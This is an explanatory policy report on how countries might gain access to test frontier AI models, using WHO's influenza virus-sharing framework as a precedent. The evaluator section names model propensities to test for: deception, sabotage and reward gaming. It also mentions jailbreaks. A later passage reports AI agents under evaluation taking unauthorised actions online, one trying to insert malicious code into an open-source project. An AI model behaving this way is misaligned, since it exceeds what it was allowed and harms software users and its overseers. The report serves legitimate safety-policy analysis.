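# Access to frontier AI models for safety testing in return for shared benefits between countries

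## Who tests frontier models and what a benefit-sharing bargain is

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, almost all in the United States and China, but the models could also cause harm in other countries. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a public debate in Germany over whether attackers might use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the country's financial system. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Netherlands published on 10 November, governments stated that no state, company or international organisation can manage such risks alone.

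Most governments can examine the most capable models only with the developer's permission, which the developer's own government can overrule. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the episode as part of a wider shift towards treating access as a matter of national security.

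One way to secure permission would be a bargain in which a country gets access to a resource and shares the gains from it in return. Member states of the World Health Organization made such a bargain in 2011, when they tied sharing influenza viruses to sharing vaccines and other benefits. Whether a similar bargain could work for AI depends partly on who the testers are and what they need from a developer.

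### What evaluators look for

An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study produced with Google's support, describes several types of assessment. Evaluators check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. They test for propensities, which are things a model tends to do whether or not anyone wants them, such as deceiving, flattering, sabotaging, or gaming the measure its trainers use to reward it. They test the safeguards by attacking them. They also study "human uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone trying to carry out a harmful task in real life.

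Developers run such tests too, usually with more access to the model than outsiders get, but they have blind spots and a commercial interest in releasing their products. Publishing more information would only partly solve this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Independent experts therefore have to examine them under controlled conditions, much as a financial auditor examines a company's books.

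### What each level of access lets a tester find

The shallowest access is the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. Testers learn rather little if they get this only after release, through the product that customers use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. By then, the public is also already exposed to any danger the testers find. The same queries before release can reveal dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) while the developer can still act. Even then, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may find no problems in an unsafe model because they did not think of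 the right prompt.

When a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could have explained. Developers can remove this source of doubt by supplying a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The tester then gets much closer to the upper limit of the model's ability, which an attacker would also reach with a good jailbreak. If the developer also shows the model's raw written reasoning, the tester can better distinguish inability from refusal or underperformance. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models with reduced or no safeguards.

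Internal information is a separate kind of access, and a tester can have a lot of it but only ordinary query access to the model, or the reverse. It covers what went into the training data, how the developer has configured the product, how the safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. Knowing how much of the training data deals with virology, for example, helps a tester decide where to probe. Full transcripts of the developer's tests can show whether a low score reflected a real limit in the model or a poor test. At a minimum, a company may offer only a yes or a no. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

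The most extensive access is recent. In September 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that it would bring evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, none of which a tester can do by querying a model. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started to give a METR team such access. This kind of access can produce an outside judgement of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,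 saying it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. A foreign government reading the assessment therefore has to take much of it on trust.

The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and to the calculations the model performs with them. With intermediate access, a tester can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or fragment of a word. A harmful answer that comes up once in a thousand tries may never appear in a few hundred samples, but a tester can use these probabilities to estimate how likely it is. The tester may also be able to fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. With full access, testers can look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty, and can alter the model's internal state to expose behaviour that would not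 show up in its answers.

Testers can do much of this testing through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, without the weights leaving the company's servers. If a tester holds a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer see what the tester does or withdraw permission. Developers of open-weight models have already published their weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test Alibaba's open Qwen models, for instance, without asking Alibaba or the Chinese government. Getting permission is therefore mostly a problem with closed models.

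Time limits what evaluators can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious vulnerabilities but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

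There is no agreed minimum level of access for safety testing. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: queries with minimal information, partial access to the model's internals with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information. Deeper access makes findings more reliable but also exposes more that a thief could use. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers agree on access in one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A country promised "access" without a specified level might therefore get very little.

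### AI safety institutes and their network

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models, though some now go by other names. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Marta Granados Hernández, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access to models before release. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and American competitiveness. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,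 some of them on unreleased models.

Few others are in that position. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, the UK institute was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety, Granados Hernández writes. Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026), and in September four cities were still competing to host it. European governments are also pooling their efforts, though they still need access to models to test. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026) reports plans for an international AI defence centre that would share good practice and try to anticipate advances in AI.

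Even the British institute cannot compel a company to submit a model, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release. The EU's AI Office is unusual in having legal powers to demand access. Wählisch sees an imbalance in voluntary access, because an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may put its future access at risk. Developers also have some reason to care who tests their models. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at UK AISI took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had given that agent internet access and had not actively monitored it.

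Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create an international network of the institutes. Its members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator, according to a UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten attended the first meeting in November 2024. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. India and China have institutes but do not belong to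 the network, although China is one of the two countries where companies build the most capable models.

Joining the network does not give an institute access to a model. The network's main product in 2026 was a guide to good practice for outside evaluators, covering topics such as how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable. Sharing the results themselves is harder than sharing methods. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that if institutes shared their findings, all of them could be well informed even if only some had models to test. But it also recognises that a company may be less willing to open its model to one institute if it expects the findings to reach nine others, and that a government may want to keep some findings to itself, such as how skilled a model is at cyberattacks. *AI Safety Institutes*,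 an article on the OECD's AI policy site from about 2024, warns that not every country has the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems, so some would need help before they could use any access they were given.

### Testing, defending and buying

"Access" to a frontier model can mean at least three things, and a bargain over one may do nothing to provide the others. The RUSI commentary distinguishes access by governments, by independent evaluators and by cybersecurity defenders. Governments and independent evaluators mainly want access so they can test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work.

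Defenders want to use the model to secure software. A software company might run a model with strong hacking skills on its own code to find and fix vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known scheme of this kind. A hospital that patches its servers with a model's help is safer, but its government has learned nothing about whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen.

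Ordinary commercial access gives paying customers the finished product with its safeguards on. It brings most of the economic value of AI, but testers get only weak evidence from querying a released model.

The same model can serve all three purposes, sometimes through the same interface. The RUSI commentary reports that some security researchers in the developers' special programmes did not understand what type of access they had, or how freely they could probe the model. The American order of June 2026 made no exceptions based on the purpose of access.

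### Access and benefit-sharing

Access and benefit-sharing is an arrangement in which whoever receives a resource shares the gains from its use with whoever provided it. The term comes from biodiversity law, chiefly the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity and its 2010 Nagoya Protocol. A drug company that wants to collect a plant abroad and study its chemistry, for example, needs prior informed consent: the country where the plant grows must agree beforehand, knowing what the company intends to do. The company also needs mutually agreed terms, a contract that settles how it may use the plant and what the country gets in return. The country may receive money, such as a royalty on any resulting drug, or other benefits, such as research findings, training or technology.

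Both parts have a plausible counterpart in AI testing. Consent would be permission to test a particular model for a stated purpose. The agreed terms would set the level of access, the time allowed, who may read the findings and what the tester's side gives in exchange. The comparison is imperfect, however. A frontier model belongs to a company, unlike the plants over which a state has sovereign rights, so consent may have to come from both the company and its government. Also, a drug company hopes to make a product from the plant, but testing produces knowledge about risk rather than anything to sell, and some of that knowledge goes straight back to the developer as a list of faults to fix.

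A bargain could run in two directions. In one, a country that hosts a developer gives foreign evaluators access to that developer's model, and the countries doing the testing owe the host a benefit in return. The host is then the provider, like a country that shares a virus sample. For example, the United States might let another country's institute test an American model before release in exchange for the findings and for expertise that American testers lack.

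In the other kind of bargain, the host country gives the benefits. It might offer cheaper use of its models, early access to them for cyber defence, or computing power. Other countries would make safety commitments in return, such as holding their own developers to common standards. Permission to test models could be one of the benefits the host gives or, if the other country has its own frontier developers, one of the commitments that country makes.

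## The case for a bargain: influenza viruses and vaccines

Influenza provides the best evidence that sharing benefits can restore access that a country has withheld. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Other governments told Indonesia that it had a duty to share, and some offered aid, but neither settled the dispute. WHO's member states resolved it in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under the framework, which is still running, companies that receive certain flu viruses promise vaccines or other benefits in return.

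### How free sharing broke down

For half a century, countries had shared flu viruses without conditions. The viruses mutate quickly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples, and WHO set up a network of laboratories in 1952 to collect them. National laboratories sent samples to a few WHO Collaborating Centres, which were specialist laboratories in richer countries. WHO experts then chose the strains most likely to spread, and manufacturers made vaccines against them. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, report that manufacturers usually made 250 to 300 million doses a year, most of which went to people in developed countries.

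The H5N1 strain of bird flu made this imbalance more alarming. It reached Indonesian poultry in 2003, and doctors diagnosed the country's first human case in July 2005. By April 2009 the virus had killed 115 of the 141 Indonesians with confirmed infections, according to the National Academies' *The Development of the PIP Framework* (2019), the record of a workshop where people from both sides looked back on the dispute. Scientists feared the virus would mutate and start spreading easily between people. They needed Indonesia's samples to spot such a change because the country had more human cases than any other.

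Indonesia at first sent samples to WHO. It then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from one of its strains. The company offered Indonesia the vaccine at US$20 a dose, according to the People's Health Movement's *Access and Benefit Sharing* (2017). At that price, one dose for each of the country's more than 200 million people would have cost over US$4 billion. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that had supplied the viruses.

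Indonesia had also failed to get supplies through WHO. Makarim Wibisono, a former Indonesian ambassador to the United Nations, told the National Academies workshop that the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had led a delegation to ask WHO for a stockpile of vaccine. WHO had no process for supplying countries directly and advised the delegation to approach the maker of oseltamivir, an antiviral medicine. The maker said Indonesia would have to wait two years because other buyers had ordered in advance. In December 2006 the minister announced that Indonesia would no longer share its H5N1 samples with WHO's centres.

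### Indonesia's case and the reply

Indonesian officials presented the refusal as a matter of principle as well as supply. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih et al., 2008) set out the government's position that a country has sovereignty over its biological materials, and that a global system for sharing them should be transparent and treat rich and poor countries fairly. The paper, which Supari co-wrote, also complained that scientists and laboratories had repeatedly broken existing UN guidelines on sharing samples, according to Devex's *Indonesia* (2008).

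The American health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties or other payments. An adviser to Supari denied this and said Indonesia wanted governments and drug companies to guarantee developing countries access to pandemic vaccines, perhaps through a multilateral trust that could buy in bulk or charge poorer countries less (Taipei Times, 2008).

Indonesia also agreed in February 2007 to give H5N1 samples to the American company Baxter in exchange for technology and expertise in making vaccines. WHO could have the samples only if it promised not to pass them to commercial companies, according to a report republished by Our World Is Not For Sale, a network of campaign groups. If every affected country had made such a deal, each might have gained something, but WHO would have had to negotiate with each one for the samples it needed to track the virus.

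Critics thought it was wrong to bargain over a dangerous virus. Richard Holbrooke, a former American ambassador to the UN, and Laurie Garrett, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses morally reprehensible. *Viral Sovereignty* (Holbrooke and Garrett, 2008) warned that a pandemic strain could emerge unnoticed and kill on the scale of the 1918 pandemic. It pointed out that scientists could test drugs against thousands of varieties of HIV because countries had contributed samples to central collections. By the summer of 2008 Indonesia had agreed to share genetic data on some H5N1 viruses, but Holbrooke and Garrett replied that nobody could check the data or develop vaccines without the viruses themselves.

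Holbrooke and Garrett had found it ludicrous to claim sovereignty over something that migrating birds carry across borders. Wibisono replied in the Indonesian press with *The responsible virus and sharing benefits* (2008). He pointed out that birds, plants and insects cross borders too, and that countries had long applied sovereignty to them under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty behind access and benefit-sharing. He also disputed the claim that drug companies had promised not to exploit shared genetic data. He wrote that companies had filed patent claims over hundreds of H5N1 sequences, and that one vaccine based on a Vietnamese strain was already licensed. He said that Indonesia had repeatedly offered more samples, but that some countries would not accept a fair contract governing their use.

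The two sides were closer on the remedy than this exchange suggests, because even people alarmed by Indonesia's refusal to share thought benefits could end it. A year earlier, Garrett had written with David Fidler, a professor of international law, that the refusal was dangerous but that developing countries had reason to ask what they gained from sharing. They proposed a stockpile in Hong Kong of more than 500 million vaccine doses, plus antivirals and protective equipment. The world's richest countries and the large Asian economies would guarantee to buy the supplies, and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum would manage them and persuade Indonesia to share. The plan came to nothing.

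Legal arguments could not settle the matter. The virus network was not based on a treaty, and the International Health Regulations in force when the dispute began, dating from 1969, did not cover influenza. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) argues that the Convention on Biological Diversity was a poor basis for Indonesia's claim, because governments wrote it to protect resources that countries conserve and cultivate, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of H5N1. Flu samples are also most valuable to humanity when countries share them widely.

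Indonesia's opponents relied on the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. These require states to give WHO "public health information" about outbreaks that might become international emergencies. The United States took this to include virus samples, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, argued that countries withholding samples would fail to comply with the regulations. But the text contains no express duty to share samples, and negotiators had treated information and samples separately in an earlier draft. Fidler suggested that these rival readings might matter less than who held the samples. When a sovereign state holds something that others need, they have to bargain for it. The same would apply to a government that can close a developer's AI model to foreigners.

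### From refusal to agreement

In February 2007 Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement, and in March the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, US$18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. Fidler reports that neither broke the deadlock. Indonesia wanted to change the terms on which everyone shared viruses, and Supari had said she would send samples only under a new mechanism that other developing countries also approved.

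After last-minute negotiations, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, passed a resolution on 23 May 2007 that linked virus sharing to benefit-sharing for the first time. Member states urged one another to share viruses promptly. They also asked the director-general to set up an international vaccine stockpile, propose ways to share benefits fairly and have a working group draft standard terms for virus transfers. The resolution, which WHO reprinted in *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008), left the legal dispute unresolved. It reaffirmed states' duties under the health regulations and also recognised their sovereign right over their biological resources, so each side could negotiate without conceding its legal position.

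Accounts differ on when Indonesia resumed sharing samples. The National Academies date it to March 2007, but Fidler reports that Indonesia was still withholding samples after a meeting in Singapore in July ended without agreement. In September, Indonesia sent some samples from two fatal cases in Bali. In November, delegates from about 100 countries met in Geneva and acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" in the system. They agreed that countries would share viruses in the meantime, as far as national laws allowed, and that WHO would immediately start disclosing where the samples went. They also asked for an advisory group with members from every region and from affected countries.

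The negotiators left much of the draft in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. They had not agreed, for example, whether virus sharing should be "free" or "mandatory". Some wanted to withhold benefits, except in an emergency, from any country that was not in good standing with the network. The final framework instead commits member states to sharing benefits with all countries according to public health risk and need.

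Negotiations lasted another three and a half years. The United States and other developed countries tried to narrow the definition of the biological materials that the new terms would cover, according to Global Health Watch's *"Milestone" virus/benefit-sharing agreement with shortcomings*. The last dispute was over whether to mention the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 biodiversity agreement. The Assembly adopted the framework by consensus on 24 May 2011. Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, told the National Academies workshop that four years was relatively quick for 194 member states.

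### How the framework works

The framework covers H5N1 and other animal-type flu viruses that have infected people and might cause a pandemic, but not seasonal flu or any other disease. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), a country that finds such a virus in a patient should quickly send a sample, where feasible, to a WHO Collaborating Centre or another specialist WHO laboratory of its choice. These laboratories and the national influenza centres belong to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), which succeeded the network that Indonesia had criticised. In 2017 GISRS had 143 national centres and 23 more specialised laboratories.

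The country that sends the sample consents in advance to other organisations receiving and using it under standard contracts, so WHO does not have to ask its permission for each new company. The country may also give the virus directly to any company, provided that a WHO laboratory gets the same material as a priority.

A contract called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1) governs the movement of the virus between laboratories in GISRS. Several of its terms address complaints that Indonesia had made. The laboratories must record shipments in a public online tracking system. They must credit the work of scientists from the laboratory that sent the virus and involve them in research on it, especially those from developing countries. Neither the sender nor the receiver should seek patents or other intellectual property rights on the material. If a laboratory seriously breaches its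 duties, WHO's director-general can suspend it from the network or revoke its status.

The specialist laboratories then assess how dangerous the virus is and prepare a version suitable for making vaccine. For instance, they may combine it with another flu virus to produce a hybrid that grows better in eggs, where manufacturers have traditionally grown flu vaccine. The terms that apply to the original sample also cover these modified viruses and any RNA, the virus's genetic material, that a laboratory extracts, so a company cannot escape its obligations by asking for the improved version. The contracts do not cover sequence data, which is the genetic code stored as information.

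A vaccine maker, university or other organisation outside GISRS that wants the virus must sign a different contract, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2), with WHO. Here the recipient takes on the benefit-sharing obligations. The model contract that WHO put before the Assembly in 2011 works as a menu, and a maker of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two of six options:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO in real time;
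- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO to buy at affordable prices, also in real time;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, including affordable royalties;
- license its intellectual property royalty-free to those manufacturers, or to WHO, which can pass the rights on to them.

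"Real time" means that WHO gets its share as the factory produces it during the pandemic. Otherwise, a country without an advance order might have to wait until richer buyers had received theirs, as Indonesia found when it tried to buy oseltamivir. A company that produced 100 million doses and had chosen the first two options at 10% would give WHO 10 million doses and sell it another 10 million at an affordable price. The "at least" is flexible, since a footnote allows WHO to negotiate each figure between 5% and 20%, and signed contracts often depart from the model.

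Other recipients have lighter obligations. A company that makes something else useful in a pandemic, such as diagnostic kits, must choose one option: donating or reserving kits, granting licences, supporting laboratories in developing countries or helping to transfer technology to them. A university or research institute need only consider contributing, for example by training laboratory staff. It has no pandemic vaccine to donate, and a heavy obligation might discourage research that benefits everyone.

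The obligations apply to each new recipient of the virus. A recipient may pass the material on only to someone who has also signed an agreement with WHO. In exceptional cases, the director-general can allow the transfer first and ask for the signature afterwards. In 2019 the Assembly amended the contract so that some indirect uses of the material also require a signature. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that waiting for signatures could delay urgent work, so WHO and its partners introduced a shipping notice that lets a virus go out while negotiations continue. A recipient that rejects the obligations has to cancel its request.

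Companies that use GISRS also pay a yearly partnership contribution. Member states set the total at half the network's running costs, which they estimated at US$56.5 million in 2011, so the companies owe about US$28 million a year between them. They split this using a formula that industry representatives agreed among themselves. The largest companies pay most of it. According to figures that the People's Health Movement compiled from WHO data, GlaxoSmithKline, Roche, Sanofi Pasteur and Novartis supplied about 80% of the US$118 million collected between 2012 and January 2017, while some small firms paid only a few thousand dollars.

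Under the first spending plan, for 2013 to 2016, WHO assigned 70% of the contribution to preparation and kept 30% for responding to a pandemic. The preparation money paid for work such as improving laboratories and helping national regulators approve vaccines. Countries therefore benefit from the bargain every year, even though they would receive the promised vaccines only in a pandemic.

### What the bargain has secured

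WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts and collected US$350 million in partnership contributions, according to its summary *15 years of PIP implementation*. It has supported 86 countries and, for a future pandemic, secured promises of about 11% of vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The breakdown of agreements below comes from WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, which leaves out contracts that newer ones have replaced.

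| Who signed | What the model contract asks | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines and antivirals | Commit to at least two of six options | 15 |
| Makers of other pandemic products | Commit to one of six options | 2 |
| Universities, research institutes and others | Consider contributing | 76, of which 29 offered a benefit |

WHO estimates that the vaccine promises amount to roughly four times what it had available in the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. In 2018 Anne Huvos, who manages the framework's secretariat, put them at about 400 million doses. That would cover only a small part of the world's population, but it is far more than Indonesia could get in 2006, when WHO had no way to supply the country with vaccine.

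The US$350 million is stronger evidence than the promised doses because WHO has received it. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so manufacturers have not yet had to hand over vaccine while their own governments were demanding it. For this reason, *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* (Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, 2023) considers celebrations of the framework premature.

There is also some evidence that the bargain restored access to viruses. At the 2018 workshop, Huvos said that the negotiations had begun to rebuild trust and had helped virus sharing resume after 2011. The National Academies' *Pathogen Sharing for Influenza Vaccine Production* (2022) repeats this judgement. It also cites a 2016 expert review, which found that WHO was implementing the framework well and that it had made the world's ability to respond to a flu pandemic more predictable. Huvos has an obvious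 interest in the framework's success, but John Lange, who had been on the American side of the dispute, agreed at the workshop that it had worked.

The history does not prove that the final contracts were necessary to get samples shared. Indonesia sent a few samples in September 2007, long before any company had signed a contract. WHO's members had by then agreed to negotiate over benefits, and the promise of a fair hearing may have helped persuade Indonesia to send them, although Fidler did not think the shipment meant Indonesia had abandoned its position.

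### Why supporters value the design

One multilateral arrangement replaces many separate deals. If each of WHO's 194 member states negotiated with each of the 15 vaccine and antiviral makers now under contract, they would need 2,910 agreements. The framework needs only 15, because WHO signs on behalf of the whole system. *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security* (Burci and Perron-Welch, 2021) calls WHO the system's steward and trustee.

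Pooling the benefits also changes who receives them. In a two-sided deal like Indonesia's with Baxter, a country must have a virus the company wants in order to benefit. Under the PIP Framework, a country can receive vaccine without having supplied a sample, and a country that supplies one does not have to show that a particular vaccine came from its virus. This weakens the direct reward for sharing, but it gives every member state a stake in keeping the system going.

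Supporters also like the framework's unusual legal form. It is a resolution, which does not bind member states, but the contracts made under it bind the laboratories and companies that sign them. Lange thought the beauty of this form was that governments had avoided a cumbersome treaty process. The contracts also bind companies directly, whereas a treaty would have bound only states, which would then have had to pass laws to make their companies comply.

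The drawback is that WHO can hold a manufacturer to its contract, at least in principle, but cannot compel a country to send a virus. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, point out that the framework imposes no treaty obligation to share samples and mostly uses non-mandatory language about doing so. Another government could therefore withhold samples, as Indonesia did. The framework relies on governments judging that they have more to gain by taking part.

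A similar design for AI would have some of the same advantages. A standard agreement with a single international body could replace developers' one-off contracts and spare smaller countries from bargaining with each company. The contract could bind a developer without a new treaty, but the developer's government could still forbid access, just as PIP contracts do not stop a government from withholding virus samples.

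It also helps that companies sign before a pandemic, when nobody knows which country will need vaccine most or which will find the dangerous virus. Once a pandemic began, a government with a vaccine factory would have much more reason to keep the doses. A bargain over AI testing might likewise be easier to reach before a particular model became the centre of a security dispute.

Yet Indonesia's success also gives other countries a reason to copy its tactics. Fidler observed in 2008 that the Assembly's resolution had shown that withholding samples was useful. Hampton and colleagues go further, arguing that linking access to benefits encourages countries to hold out for better terms in private deals. They propose separating the two issues, so that countries share pathogens as openly as possible and everyone gets fair access to medicines whether or not they have samples to offer. Indonesia's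 experience raises a doubt about that proposal, because the two issues were separate before 2007 and the sharing of viruses worked far better than the sharing of vaccines.

Huvos doubted that others could easily copy the whole model. She told the workshop that the interests in influenza support one another: governments need vaccines for their people, countries must share viruses to get good vaccines, and companies need the viruses to make products they can sell. Solomon thought extending the approach to other diseases would probably take another crisis.

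Those interests do not match as well for AI. A vaccine maker has a commercial reason to pay for a virus, but testing a model gives a foreign institute nothing to sell. Indonesia withheld its samples to get something the other side could supply, whereas a government that closes a model to foreigners for fear of theft or misuse may value secrecy more than anything they could offer in return.

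## Proposals for AI and the terms of a standard access agreement

Since 2023 researchers have proposed several international bargains over AI, and many use nuclear energy rather than influenza as their model. In the usual version, countries with frontier developers share the benefits of AI, and other countries accept safety rules in return. No published proposal appears to apply the PIP Framework to the testing of AI models. Several of the AI proposals involve evaluators, but mostly to enforce the safety rules. The contracts that developers have already signed with evaluators are a better guide to the terms on which a foreign institute might test a model.

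### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

The resources are computing power, data, skilled people and information about how to train models. Computing power is fairly easy to share, because a provider that offers it over the internet can increase, reduce or withdraw it. But each resource is of limited use without the others. A country with plenty of chips still needs engineers, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. These resources could also help someone build a dangerous model.

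Testing takes computing power and skilled people as well as permission. A host country could therefore offer a foreign institute training and computing time along with permission to test, which would help countries that could not otherwise use the permission.

Access to finished systems can mean an app, a connection that lets other software use the model (an API), or a model that anyone can download. Price is one obstacle: in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost US$20 a month worldwide, or US$240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. A company could charge less there, but customers in richer countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise exports. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly US$8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI. Cheaper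 access might help a country's economy but would do little to help its safety testers.

Money is the most flexible benefit because the recipient can spend it on anything, including needs unrelated to AI. Companies could pay out part of their profits directly, or a public body could collect the money and distribute it, as WHO does with the yearly contributions from flu vaccine makers. Dennis and colleagues think companies and shareholders might well resist this. They also point out that redistributing money from a single technology on a large scale would be unusual.

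### Benefits in return for safety rules

The argument for attaching conditions to these benefits starts from a collective action problem. All countries may be safer if everyone follows common standards for AI, but each may hope to gain by ignoring them, especially if it wants to build its own AI industry. Limiting the benefits to countries that take part gives each a reason to follow the standards. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could propose a global agreement of this kind, with members committing to develop AI safely and to keep high-risk models away from non-members.

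*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described an early version called the Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership of governments and companies would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lacked it. The paper cited Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries, as one precedent. The Collaborative's main purpose would be to spread useful technology. More speculatively, the paper suggested that it could admit only countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict military uses. The paper also noted that the most powerful systems may be general-purpose, which makes it hard to spread their benefits without spreading their dangers. Later proposals share this difficulty.

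*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed more definite terms for the exchange. Its name echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to international arrangements for promoting civilian nuclear power while limiting the spread of weapons. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. The countries that stood to gain most from AI would have to provide the benefits, partly to compensate others for the cost of regulation. Recipients would have a large say in what they received, which might be subsidised use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

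O'Keefe thought this threat was credible because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips. But he worried that a country might take the benefits and then leave. A country that had received chips or a model's weights could keep them after breaking its promises, whereas a provider could switch off a subscription. He therefore wanted benefits that would be valuable to the recipient but would not destabilise the agreement if the recipient defected.

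*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also uses chips as the main incentive. It proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to set standards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries follow them. Under a second agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not comply, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield argues that the threat would remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years or even months. A country could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier, so it would have to keep complying.

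These proposals differ from the influenza bargain in who controls the scarce good. Indonesia held the virus samples, and richer countries had to offer something to get them. Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, the countries that control the chips also write most of the rules. They might use that position to get safety commitments from other countries, but it gives them no obvious reason to open their own models to foreign testers.

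Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) comes closest to proposing such access. It considers what the American government could gain by sharing. In one example, the United States gives allies monitored access to unreleased frontier models, and the allies take steps at home to stop the spread of AI weapons. In another, it gives rivals narrow AI models useful mainly for defence, and the rivals promise to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models.

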